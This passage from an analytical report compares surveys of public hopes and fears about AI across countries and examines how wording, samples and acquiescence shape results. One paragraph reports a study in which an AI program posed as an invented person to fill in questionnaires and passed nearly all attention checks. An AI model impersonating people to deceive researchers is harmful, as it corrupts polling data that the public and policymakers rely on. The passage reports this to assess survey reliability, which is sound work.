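| Medical help | 25% / 21% (with living forever) | +24 | 74 (with other social services) |
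| Job destruction | 8% / 51% (with loss of relationships) | −34 | 144 |
| Loss of control | 7% / 45% (more powerful computers) | −46 | 49 |
| Less human contact | 8% / 51% | −49 | 11 |
| Surveillance | Not asked | −51 (in private life) | 17 (loss of privacy) |
| Harmful use by people | 17% / 34% (smarter weapons) | −66 (criminal misuse) | 66 (irresponsible use) |

People in all three countries rated everyday help and medical help highest. Both are fairly modest aims. People liked a machine that takes over chores or improves their health, but were much less sure about one that lets them live forever.

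Loss of control, job destruction, less human contact and harmful use put people off in Britain, Germany and the United States, but their ranking depends on the survey method. Germans rated 21 of the 71 scenarios more negatively than the destruction of many jobs, while Americans writing in their own words mentioned job losses more than twice as often as any other fear. Less human contact was among the most unpopular images in Britain and Germany, but few Americans brought it up themselves.

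A rating measures how bad an image seems once a researcher has described it, while a count of people's own words measures how readily it comes to mind. People may find the loss of human contact very unpleasant but rarely think of it in connection with AI. The same may be true of surveillance, although the American category of irresponsible use included some fears of unauthorised surveillance.

Jobs were also prominent in another American study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. People may still find extinction terrible but too remote to act on. The German participants, for example, thought AI was likely to destroy many jobs but unlikely to destroy humanity.

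## What do the largest agree-or-disagree surveys show, and where do countries split?

The surveys that cover the most countries use fewer and simpler statements than the studies in Britain, Germany and the United States. For the fifth annual AI Monitor, one of the largest of these surveys, Ipsos (2026) questioned 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, about 735 per country on average. On average, 51% agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, 50% agreed that such products and services make them nervous, and 55% agreed that they have more benefits than drawbacks. The averages count every country equally, regardless of population.

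### Excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

Few countries look like the average. The table gives the percentages who agreed with each statement in eight of them.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | 85% |
| India | 79% | 63% | 80% |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 67% |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 50% |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | 37% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 38% |
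| Great Britain | 29% | 62% | 38% |
| Canada | 26% | 67% | 34% |

Countries differ more in excitement than in nervousness. Excitement runs from 26% in Canada to 83% in China, a range of 57 points. Nervousness runs from 30% in Israel to 67% in Canada and Australia, a range of 37. Regional averages also differ more in excitement. In Asia and the Pacific, 64% were excited and 52% nervous, compared with 56% and 47% in Latin America, 39% and 50% in Europe, and 29% and 65% in North America.

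Europeans were no more nervous about AI than people in Asia and the Pacific, but they were much less excited, so it is misleading to describe Asia as hopeful and Europe as afraid. Nervousness was more common in the English-speaking countries. In the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, between 62% and 67% said that AI makes them nervous, and the only other countries above 60% were India and Thailand.

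The share of people in a country who are excited about AI poorly predicts the share who are nervous about it. Across the 32 countries, the correlation between the two percentages is about −0.16, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries. Excitement is high in both South Korea and India, but the share who are nervous is 23 points higher in India, where at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Japan is below average on both.

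### What has changed since 2022

Ipsos reports that nervousness is higher than in 2022 in every country. Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 editions of its survey. ChatGPT appeared between those editions, so it is a plausible cause, but a yearly survey can't separate its effect from that of other events in that period.

The changes since 2025 are smaller. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) gives averages of 52% excited and 53% nervous across 30 countries. The 2026 averages come from a different set of countries, only 28 of which have comparable 2025 figures. In those 28, excitement fell by an average of about 2 points, with declines in 19 countries and increases in eight, and nervousness fell by about 1.5 points. The declines in both contrast with the headline of Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which is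 about a deepening divide between wonder and worry.

Belief in the benefits of AI also weakened in 17 of the 28 countries, and the average fell from 56% to 54%. Comparing Stanford HAI's figure of 59% for 2025 with the 55% for 2026 would make the fall look about twice as large as it was.

Sample sizes differ by country. With 1,000 people surveyed each year, a change of less than about 4 points may well be chance, and with 500, a change of less than about 6. Some changes were clearly larger. In Germany, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 49% to 37% within a year. Excitement in Britain fell from 37% to 29%, and nervousness fell by 10 points in both Chile and Türkiye. Nervousness in Japan has risen every year since 2023, from 23% to 31%, but only Israelis are less nervous than the Japanese.

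### What people expect AI to do

On average, 54% of respondents agreed that AI products had profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, and 66% expected them to do so in the next three to five years. Among workers, 62% said AI had saved them time at work in the past year.

People were less confident about the wider effects. Fewer than half expected AI to improve their country's economy, their health or the job market. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) shows that only 18% of people in Britain thought more use of AI would improve the national economy over the next three to five years, even though 45% of British workers said it had saved them time.

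In the 2026 report, an average of 49% agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the environmental costs, and 39% disagreed. In Britain, 49% disagreed. The report's introduction contradicts these results, stating that at least two in three people in every country agreed.

Surprisingly, more respondents trusted AI not to discriminate against any group (55% on average) than trusted other people not to (47%). Swedes trusted both the least, at 33% for AI and 24% for people.

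### Europe in more detail

Eurobarometer covers Europe with better samples. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (Special Eurobarometer 554, 2024) surveyed 26,415 people aged 15 and over in all 27 EU countries in April and May 2024. In most countries, interviewers followed random routes from a randomly chosen address, then picked one member of each household at random. They spoke to people at home or, in a few countries, by video. This produces a probability sample, which also reaches people who would never join an online panel.

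| Statement about robots and AI | Agree | Change since 2017 | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are good for society, because they help people | 63% | −5 points | Denmark, 84% | France and Romania, 53% |
| They require careful management | 84% | −4 points | Finland, 97% | Romania, 67% |
| They steal people's jobs | 66% | −6 points | Greece, 79% | Netherlands, 41% |
| More jobs will disappear than new ones appear | 66% | −8 points | Greece, 80% | Denmark, 45% |
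| They can make accurate decisions at work | 53% | Not asked in 2017 | Slovakia, 73% | Finland, 32% |
| People should use them more widely outside work | 48% | Not asked in 2017 | Poland, 63% | France, 33% |

The 84% who want careful management seem to want rules for powerful technology rather than to be expressing widespread fear, since people who like AI often want such rules too. Agreement was highest in Finland, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Danes were also the most likely to call robots and AI good for society, and 80% of Finns had a positive view of their use at work. Romanians were among the least convinced of the benefits and the least likely to ask for careful management.

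Job fears are a better sign of pessimism, though not a perfect one. The Danes and the Dutch were less worried about jobs than most, and the Greeks were more worried and less hopeful. But Slovakia came second for both hope and fear, with 80% of Slovaks calling robots and AI good for society and 79% expecting them to destroy more jobs than they create. The Finns don't fit a single scale from hope to fear either, since they liked AI at work but nearly two-thirds disagreed that it could make accurate decisions there.

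Agreement with both hopeful and fearful statements fell between 2017 and 2024, and people became less worried about job destruction. Their overall judgements, however, got worse. The share who thought the latest digital technologies, including AI, have a positive impact on the economy fell by 13 points to 62%, and the share who saw a positive impact on society fell by 8 points to 56%. Some of these changes may come from the questionnaire, because the European Commission had added an introduction that described AI and gave examples such as ChatGPT and medical diagnosis.

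#### The next twenty years

A few months later, in September and October 2024, interviewers questioned 34,207 people in 35 countries, about 26,500 of them in the EU, for the European Commission's *European citizens’ knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), or Special Eurobarometer 557. Verian, the company that carried out both surveys, reported in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that 55% of EU citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on their way of life over the next 20 years and 35% expected a negative one.

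A majority were positive about AI, but it ranked near the bottom of the technologies in the same survey, according to Trust-IT Services' *The role of science communication in the EU*. Some 87% expected a positive effect from renewable energy and 79% from information and communication technology.

The survey also included the reverse statement, that AI and automation will create more jobs than they eliminate. Only 30% agreed, which fits the pessimism in the spring survey responses, but just 40% disagreed, and the other 30% did neither. In the spring, 66% had agreed that more jobs would disappear than appear. The firm majority expecting job losses therefore depends partly on a statement that mentions those losses directly.

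The AI questions in a newer Eurobarometer, from February and March 2026, focus on what holds people back from using AI, according to the European Commission's *Protecting children is a high priority for 92% of Europeans*, so they don't directly update these hopes and fears. About 40% of EU citizens used generative AI tools at least weekly, and concern about privacy or data protection was one of the main barriers to using them more, at 39%, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026).

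Eurobarometer and the AI Monitor give different impressions of some countries. In the 2024 Eurobarometer, 79% of Swedes had a positive view of robots and AI at work, the third-highest share in the EU. In the 2026 AI Monitor, only 36% of Swedes were excited about AI products and 57% were nervous. Opinion may have cooled in two years, but the statements also differ a lot, and many people approve of a machine at work without being excited about it.

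### Checking the split with another method

Most of the countries that look most hopeful in the AI Monitor are outside Europe, so their results can't be checked against Eurobarometer. A better check is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, by telephone in richer countries such as Japan and South Korea and face to face in countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil. In Australia and the United States, it used probability-based panels.

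The centre asked people in 25 countries the same question it asks its American panel, which is whether they are mainly excited about AI, mainly concerned or equally both. The median shares were 16% mainly excited, 34% mainly concerned and 42% equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that "equally both" was the most common answer in 15 countries and "mainly excited" in none. Mainly excited people outnumbered the mainly concerned only in South Korea and Israel.

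The next table sets the 2026 AI Monitor beside country results from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

| Country | Ipsos: excited | Ipsos: nervous | Pew Research Center: mainly excited | Mainly concerned | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |
| India | 79% | 63% | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 43% | 14% | 32% | 49% | 5% |
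| Japan | 47% | 31% | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
| Brazil | 52% | 41% | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | 13% | 39% | 46% | 2% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |

The lower figures for excitement alone don't contradict the AI Monitor, where people can agree that they are both excited and nervous. If the two surveys measure the same national differences, countries should still rank in a similar order.

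The country patterns in the two surveys match only in part, and more closely for worry than for enthusiasm. Across the 22 countries in both, those with more people excited in the AI Monitor tended to have fewer who were mainly concerned in the other survey a year earlier (a correlation of about −0.5). The correlation between the share excited in the AI Monitor and the share mainly excited in the earlier survey was only about 0.2.

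The contrast between South Korea and the United States holds up well, since South Koreans were the least concerned of the 25 publics surveyed, and Americans and Italians were the most concerned. Few Indians were mainly concerned, but only 16% were mainly excited and a quarter gave no answer. In Indonesia, one of the most excited countries in the AI Monitor, twice as many people were mainly concerned as mainly excited. Brazil was on the hopeful side in the AI Monitor but on the worried side in this survey. China, the most excited country in the AI Monitor, wasn't included, so its result can't be checked in the same way.

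### Why do countries differ?

#### Economic expectations

In 2025, Ipsos linked excitement about AI to a country's economic outlook, and its 2026 report develops the idea. In countries that are excited about AI, Ipsos sees a strong correlation between that excitement and the belief that AI will improve the national economy. It describes the split as one between countries that are protecting the status quo and countries that want to change theirs, not simply between emerging and established economies. It suggests that many people see technology as a short cut to fixing a broken system.

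This evidence is partly circular, because the belief that AI will improve the economy is itself an opinion about AI, and people who are enthusiastic about AI will probably expect it to help with most things. A country's wealth doesn't depend on opinions of AI, but it doesn't reliably predict excitement. In South Korea and Singapore, which are both rich, 74% and 61% of people were excited. Within the EU, wealthy Denmark was the most hopeful country, and the least hopeful were Romania, which is much poorer, and France, which is not.

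Among individuals, richer people are more positive about AI, although poorer people should be the keenest if people favoured it because they had the most to gain. In Eurobarometer 554, 52% of those who had difficulty paying their bills most of the time called robots and AI good for society, compared with 66% of those who almost never had difficulty. Ipsos also finds that people with higher incomes are the most positive and the least nervous. Living in a growing economy may still make rich and poor alike more hopeful about technology, but showing this would take a measure of economic confidence that doesn't mention AI.

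#### Trust in government

People may fear AI less where they think their government can control it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines several large surveys, describes people in Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI. People in North America and Europe have lower expectations and are more sceptical.

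The 25-country survey gives this explanation some support. The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and its correlation with the share who were mainly concerned is about −0.5. Differences in trust could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the differences in concern. Several countries don't fit this pattern. Most Australians and Canadians trusted their countries to regulate AI (65% and 64%), but nearly half were mainly concerned. In Japan, only 41% trusted their country to regulate it, yet just 28% were mainly concerned.

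Trust also seems to be linked more to optimism than to a lack of nervousness. In two of the optimistic Southeast Asian countries, 61% of respondents in Thailand and 58% in Singapore said AI makes them nervous, above the average of 50%.

The influence could also run the other way, since people who like AI may see less need for strict rules and so be easier to satisfy. Pew Research Center reports that in many countries, trust in the country's regulation of AI is related to party affiliation or support for the governing coalition, so part of that trust is an opinion of the government in general.

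#### Experience of AI

In the AI Monitor, excitement is highest where people say that AI has already changed their lives. In China 85% said so, in South Korea 75%, in Britain 35% and in France 32%. Across the 32 countries, the correlation between excitement and reporting such a change is about 0.95. This may not show that using AI makes people like it. The correlation is so close to 1 that the two statements may largely measure the same enthusiasm, since a person delighted with AI is more likely to describe its effect as profound.

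Within countries, people who are more familiar with the technology also tend to be more hopeful about it. Among EU workers who knew how their employer used digital technologies to manage staff, 79% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 46% of those who didn't know. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, twice the share among those who had heard a little. Poushter and colleagues also found that in Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often.

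But EU workers who knew about their employer's technology were also somewhat more likely to agree with the negative statements, such as the one about AI stealing jobs. And enthusiasm may lead to familiarity, because people who like a technology read about it and try it out.

Familiarity explains even less about the differences between countries. About half of people in Japan (53%) and the United States (47%) had heard or read a lot about AI, but 28% of Japanese were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans. In India, where few people were mainly concerned, only 14% had heard a lot.

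#### A general tendency to agree or to trust

Some of the split between countries may have little to do with AI. One AI Monitor statement doesn't mention AI: "I trust people not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people". Agreement ranged from 81% in India to 24% in Sweden, and across the 32 countries it correlates at about 0.7 with excitement about AI. Economic hopes for AI, AI regulation and experience of AI can't easily explain why people in the more excited countries also trust one another more to be fair.

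One possible reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Where it is stronger, people should look more excited about AI, more trusting of other people and more nervous. People in India and Thailand did look more nervous, but nervousness was below average in China, Indonesia and South Korea. Acquiescence may therefore inflate the Indian figures, but it can't account for the whole split.

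Alternatively, people in some countries may be more trusting or optimistic about most things, including AI. South Korea is again an exception, because only 35% of people there trusted others not to discriminate.

#### Who ends up in the sample

The AI Monitor relies mainly on online samples, which in poorer countries are more urban, better educated and better off than the population as a whole. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 89% of Indonesians agreed that they had a good understanding of what AI is. In a face-to-face survey a year earlier, 43% of Indonesians had heard or read nothing at all about it. In South Africa, the figures were 83% and 34%. Neither the extra year nor the difference between the questions seems enough to explain such gaps, so the makeup of the online samples may be part of the reason.

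City dwellers are also more hopeful, at least in Europe. In Eurobarometer 554, 60% of people in large towns thought digital technologies had a positive impact on society, compared with 50% in rural villages. If Indian cities and villages differed by the same 10 points, even a sample taken entirely from cities would exaggerate hope by less than 10 points, whereas Britain and India are 50 points apart on excitement.

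The difference between an online city dweller and somebody who has never heard of AI is probably much greater. Pew Research Center found that only 46% of Indians had heard or read about AI in early 2025. If 79% of that group were excited and nobody else was, about 36% of all Indian adults would be excited, not far above the British 29%. This is only an illustration, since awareness has presumably grown and people can react to a description of something new. But it shows that who was sampled could account for much of India's lead.

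The same argument doesn't work for South Korea, where only 21% had heard nothing about AI and a telephone survey also found unusually little concern.

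## How far do the answers depend on the wording and the sample?

In South Korea, 74% of people told Ipsos that AI products excite them, but only 22% told Pew Research Center that AI makes them more excited than concerned. Both the questions and the samples differed, so either could explain the gap. The effect of wording is easier to study in the United States, where several pollsters asked random samples of adults general questions about AI in 2026. Roser (2026) compared five of these surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. He left out opt-in panels, so the differences between the five results come mostly from what the pollsters asked and how they asked it.

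### Five questions in one country

Three of the five pollsters offered a middle option. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) included "equally concerned and excited". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, placed "equal" between two degrees of positive and two of negative.

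The other two offered only a positive and a negative answer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll, and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) used an online panel that Ipsos recruits at random.

| Survey in 2026 | Question and answers | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June (3,488 adults) | How does the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you feel: mainly excited, mainly concerned, or both equally? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
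| Gallup, May (3,270 adults) | "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?": more good than harm, equal amounts, more harm than good | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June and July (1,320 adults) | Over the next 10 years, "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be": very or somewhat positive, equal, somewhat or very negative | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University, March (1,397 adults) | When it comes to "your day-to-day life", will AI do more good than harm or more harm than good? | 34% | Not offered | 55% |
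| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October (2,545 adults) | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | Not offered | 57% |

The opening words of Gallup's question come from the previous year's report, Bentley-Gallup (2025). The last row paraphrases the question whose results appear in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys, as Roser stresses. The gap ranges from 15 points in the last survey to 43 in the first. The positive share ranges from 9% to 42% and varies more than the negative share, so a newspaper could cite a good survey to report that one in eleven Americans is positive about AI, or that two in five are.

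Roser's finding holds for broad questions about AI and society, but not "no matter how you ask." The people who judged AI bad for society by 57% to 42% were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%). Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on health care, where 43% expected more good and 45% more harm. When Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI "programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, 41% answered good and 40% bad. Mentioning ChatGPT probably made people think of a tool they had used rather than of AI in general.

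### What happens to the people in the middle?

Pew's and Quinnipiac's results seem to show the effect of offering a middle option. In Pew's survey, which offered one, 52% were negative, 37% were in the middle and 9% were positive. In Quinnipiac's, which did not, 55% were negative, 34% were positive and 11% gave no opinion. The negative share was only 3 points higher in Quinnipiac's survey, which is within the two surveys' combined margin of error, but the positive share was nearly four times as large. This pattern would be expected if most of Pew's middle group would give the positive answer when asked to pick a side.

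That would be an important discovery about the middle group, but the two polls differed in much more than whether they offered a middle option. Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, and a person can be more concerned than excited about AI while still expecting it to do more good than harm. Most of Pew's respondents answered online in June, while Quinnipiac's spoke to an interviewer in March, and some people give more favourable answers to an interviewer. To isolate the effect of the middle option, a pollster would need to divide one sample at random, ask both halves the same question and offer the option to only one half.

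Quinnipiac also asked about people's own daily lives, which seems to raise the positive share. In the October poll, the share who called AI good for them was 8 points higher than the share who called it good for society. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* describes a survey of voters in which 50% thought AI was good in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society. Some of the 25 extra points in Quinnipiac's positive share may therefore come from asking about daily life rather than from the missing middle option.

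Gallup's survey and the October poll are a closer match. Both used online panels recruited at random, and both asked for a judgement of AI in general. The October poll offered no middle option, and its positive share was 33 points higher than Gallup's and its negative share 18 points higher. On this comparison, about a third of the middle group would answer negatively if they had to choose a side. The surveys were five months apart and worded differently, but comparing them is probably a better guide to the middle group than comparing Pew with Quinnipiac.

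Experiments on other subjects suggest that these people may not have strong feelings. In *The Measurement of a Middle Position in Attitude Surveys* (1980), Presser and Schuman reported five tests in which they offered a middle option to a random part of the sample. Many more people chose the middle when it was offered, but the balance between the two sides changed little. The option most affected people without strong feelings. If answers about AI followed the same pattern, about 80% of those who took a side would be negative whether or not Gallup offered a middle option. In the October poll, only 58% were. So either the middle option attracts hopeful people more than fearful ones when the subject is AI, or the other differences between the surveys matter a lot.

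Milder answers also draw people out of the middle. Annenberg and Gallup found the same negative share, 39%, but Annenberg's positive share was twice as high and its middle group was 17 points smaller. More than half of Annenberg's positive respondents chose "somewhat positive", an answer Gallup didn't offer. Someone who expects AI to be slightly positive may hesitate to say it does more good than harm.

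Pew's 9% includes only Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI, so it understates how many are excited. Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern in separate questions, and found that 35% of respondents were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Most excited people would have to choose one of Pew's other two answers, because they are at least as concerned as they are excited.

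### Why do people agree with opposite statements?

In the AI Monitor and much of Eurobarometer, people say whether they agree or disagree with a statement, so their answers are open to acquiescence. People may agree because it is polite, because they assume that whoever wrote the statement had a reason to, or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Those with no firm opinion are especially likely to do this. None of the five questions uses this format, so none is open to acquiescence in its usual form.

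The effect on a percentage is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of people who agree with everything and *p* the share of the others who really do agree with the statement. The survey will then show

agreement = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

If 10% of people agree with every statement, a hope or fear that half of the others share will be recorded at 55% instead of 50%. A belief that only 20% of the others hold will be recorded at 28%, so unpopular views of AI gain the most. This habit of agreeing, known as acquiescence, also increases the number of people who appear to hold both hopes and fears. In principle, it alone could explain why at least 11% of respondents worldwide in 2025 said both that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and that the products made them nervous.

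Schuman and Presser describe a classic test in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They read one group of Americans the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They read another group the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. A pollster who had used only one statement would have reported a clear majority for it.

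Ipsos (2025) reports that most people in its Global Trends survey believe technology is needed to solve the world's problems, and that most of the same people also feel that technological progress is "destroying our lives". Ipsos treats this as a real tension and sees the same one in attitudes to AI. Ipsos may be right, because a person can think that technology cures diseases and ruins childhoods. But both statements are sweeping, and someone who tends to agree with survey statements would accept both without feeling any tension.

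In 2024, Eurobarometer came close to repeating the crime test with AI by putting opposite statements about jobs to two different samples of EU citizens. In one sample, 66% agreed with the pessimistic statement, and in the other, 30% agreed with the optimistic one. People who agree with everything would have accepted the optimistic statement, so if the samples were alike, they made up at most 30% of the public. Even if they made up the full 30%, another 36% really expected a net loss of jobs and nobody really expected a gain. Acquiescence could therefore have turned a pessimistic minority into a majority, but it couldn't have produced the pessimists' lead over the optimists.

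A balanced questionnaire includes equal numbers of hopeful and fearful statements. Subtracting a person's agreement with the fearful statements from their agreement with the hopeful ones cancels out their readiness to agree with anything. But it also hides the difference between ambivalence and indifference, as it did when Moreira and colleagues subtracted fear from hope.

Forced choice is the other common remedy, but it hides mixed and weak opinions. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 65% of Australians chose the answer in its title and 35% chose the opposite. These figures add up to 100%, so they don't show how many people were undecided. In the three American surveys that offered a middle option, 35% to 52% of people chose it. There is no reason to think Australians are so much more decided than Americans,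 and fewer than half of Australians were mainly concerned in Pew Research Center's survey earlier that year.

A better way to avoid acquiescence without hiding mixed feelings is to ask about each feeling separately and offer degrees of it as answers, as Quinnipiac did. Its results also provide a rough check on the AI Monitor, which used agree-disagree statements and ran at about the same time. In the AI Monitor, 33% of Americans agreed that AI products make them excited, close to the 35% who told Quinnipiac they were excited about AI. If many Americans were agreeing out of habit, the AI Monitor figure should be clearly higher, unless some other error cancelled out the effect. The figures for fear differ more, with 64% nervous in the AI Monitor and 80% concerned in Quinnipiac's survey, but "nervous" is a stronger word than "concerned". The check covers only the United States, and acquiescence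 may be more common in some of the countries where excitement is highest.

### Reasons and definitions inside the question

One Eurobarometer statement is that robots and AI are good for society "because they help people", which combines a judgement with an argument for it. Somebody who thinks that AI helps people but harms society overall cannot answer accurately, and every respondent is reminded of a benefit just before giving an opinion. No version of the statement ends with "because they do dangerous work" or mentions a drawback.

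In 2024, 63% agreed with the statement. In the same survey, 56% thought the latest digital technologies, including AI, had a positive impact on society, and a few months later 55% expected AI to have a positive effect on their way of life. Neither of those questions included a reason. The reason may account for roughly the whole gap of 7 or 8 points, although some of it could come from people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, and the questions weren't about exactly the same thing.

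Loaded words don't always have much effect. In Eurobarometer, 66% agreed that robots and AI "steal" people's jobs, and the same share agreed with the more neutral statement that more jobs will disappear than appear. The two claims aren't identical, but if the word "steal" had swayed many people either way, the results would probably have differed.

Definitions can also matter, because they affect which kind of AI people think about. When Pew Research Center first asked Americans about concern and excitement, in November 2021, it described "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn human tasks, and gave harmless examples such as recognising speech or pictures. From December 2022 it dropped the description and referred only to "artificial intelligence (AI)", but it presents all the results as one series.

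The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% with the old wording in 2021 and 38% with the new wording in 2022. It then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 with no further change of wording, so the new wording can't explain that rise. The new wording could still have hidden a small change in opinion between 2021 and 2022, if its effect offset that change.

### Who is answering?

A good question doesn't help much if some of the answers are false. On an opt-in panel, the fastest way to earn rewards is to click through a questionnaire without reading it. Some respondents also lie about who they are to qualify for more surveys.

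False answers distort a poll most when the true figure is small. Roser gives what he calls an appalling example, an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its own panel the same question, 3% agreed. In a 2022 Pew test on an opt-in sample, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Many had probably just clicked "yes", which a pollster can't distinguish from acquiescence.

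Something similar may have happened with AI and jobs. CBS News (2026) published a YouGov poll of 2,064 adults in May. YouGov's panel members sign themselves up. The table lists this poll beside two probability samples from the same year.

| Effect of AI on the number of jobs | CBS News, opt-in | Quinnipiac University, probability | Pew Research Center, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More jobs | 18% | 7% | 5% |
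| Fewer jobs | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Little or no effect | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Not sure or no answer | 0% | 5% | 15% |

The three surveys agree that a large majority expects fewer jobs, but they disagree about how few people expect more. If 12% of the CBS respondents picked "increase", the first answer on the list, without thinking, and the rest answered like Quinnipiac's, the result would be 18% for more jobs, 62% for fewer and 16% for no effect, which is close to what CBS News found. This doesn't prove that it happened, because the questions also differed. For example, Pew asked about the next 20 years and offered "not sure".

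Weighting doesn't solve this problem. CBS News weighted its sample by gender, age, race and education, among other things, but a careless respondent still counts as much as a careful one of the same age. Findings about young adults need particular caution, given the Holocaust and submarine examples. CBS News found that younger Americans were less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. But in Quinnipiac's poll, the youngest generation was the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 81%. The sample may not fully explain the CBS result, because adults under 30 were also slightly less pessimistic than the public as a whole (75% against 79%) in Gallup's randomly recruited panel.

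AI can now produce false survey answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI program that filled in questionnaires while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Removing people who fail such checks, as the German study of 71 scenarios did, is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it was. Westwood's test doesn't show how many such programs take part in real polls, or whether their answers would make the public look more hopeful or more afraid. Random recruitment offers some protection, since a program can't sign itself up, but a panel member could still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire.

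### Which findings survive?

Rankings are among the safest results when every item has the same question and answer options. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one. For privacy and data security, the figures were 6% and 69%. A general tendency to choose positive or middle answers would affect both areas, so it can't easily explain a difference this large. Annenberg asked about the two areas four months apart, but answers to its general question about AI's impact on the country hardly changed in that time. The order of neighbouring areas is less certain. Employment's net score (positive minus negative answers) was only 4 points higher than that of children's safety online, and slightly different wording could reverse their order.

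Large gaps also persist, even in weaker samples. Every American survey that asked about jobs found several times as many people expecting fewer jobs as expecting more. Claims about majorities depend much more on the wording and the sample. Whether most Americans are negative about AI, for example, depends on whether one cites Gallup's 39% or the October poll's 57%. Adding mild answers to strong ones can also create a majority. Roser counts 73% of Americans as concerned that AI could threaten human survival, including 35% who are only "somewhat" concerned.

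Measuring a trend requires the same wording each time, and Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. Even with fixed wording, the size of a change can differ between surveys. Between the spring or early summer of 2025 and the same part of 2026, the negative share rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's survey, 8 in Gallup's and 2 in Pew's. Together, these increases are good evidence that opinion worsened, but the size of the change depends on which question is used. Most of Quinnipiac's increase corresponds to a fall in the share without an opinion, from 18% to 11%, while the positive share fell by only 4 points.

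Over the two years before that, the share of negative answers fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 in Gallup's surveys, but only from 52% to 50% in Pew's. People may have begun to see less harm in AI without becoming less concerned about it, or one question may have detected a change that the other didn't. A trend that appears in only one survey is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears in several.

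A steady percentage can also hide many people changing their answers. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both early spring and summer 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Some people had changed their minds within four months, and others had probably never had a firm opinion and chose a slightly different answer the second time.

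## Are the hopeful and the fearful the same people?

Many people are both hopeful and fearful about AI. In some countries, the published percentages alone are high enough that many people must be both, and studies that look at each person's answers find a large overlap elsewhere too. The number who feel strongly both ways is much less certain, because most surveys can't distinguish strong mixed feelings from weak ones.

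### What two percentages can prove

Suppose that A% of people agree with a hopeful statement and B% agree with a fearful one. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two groups. If A and B add up to more than 100, some people must also belong to both groups, so the overlap has a minimum:

max(0, A + B − 100) ≤ overlap ≤ min(A, B)

The share who agree with neither statement is 100 − A − B + overlap, so it rises by one point for each extra point of overlap. The table applies both formulas to the shares of people in the 2026 AI Monitor who said AI products make them excited and the shares who said AI products make them nervous.

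| Country | Excited | Nervous | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% | 42% to 63% | 0% to 21% |
| China | 83% | 40% | 23% to 40% | 0% to 17% |
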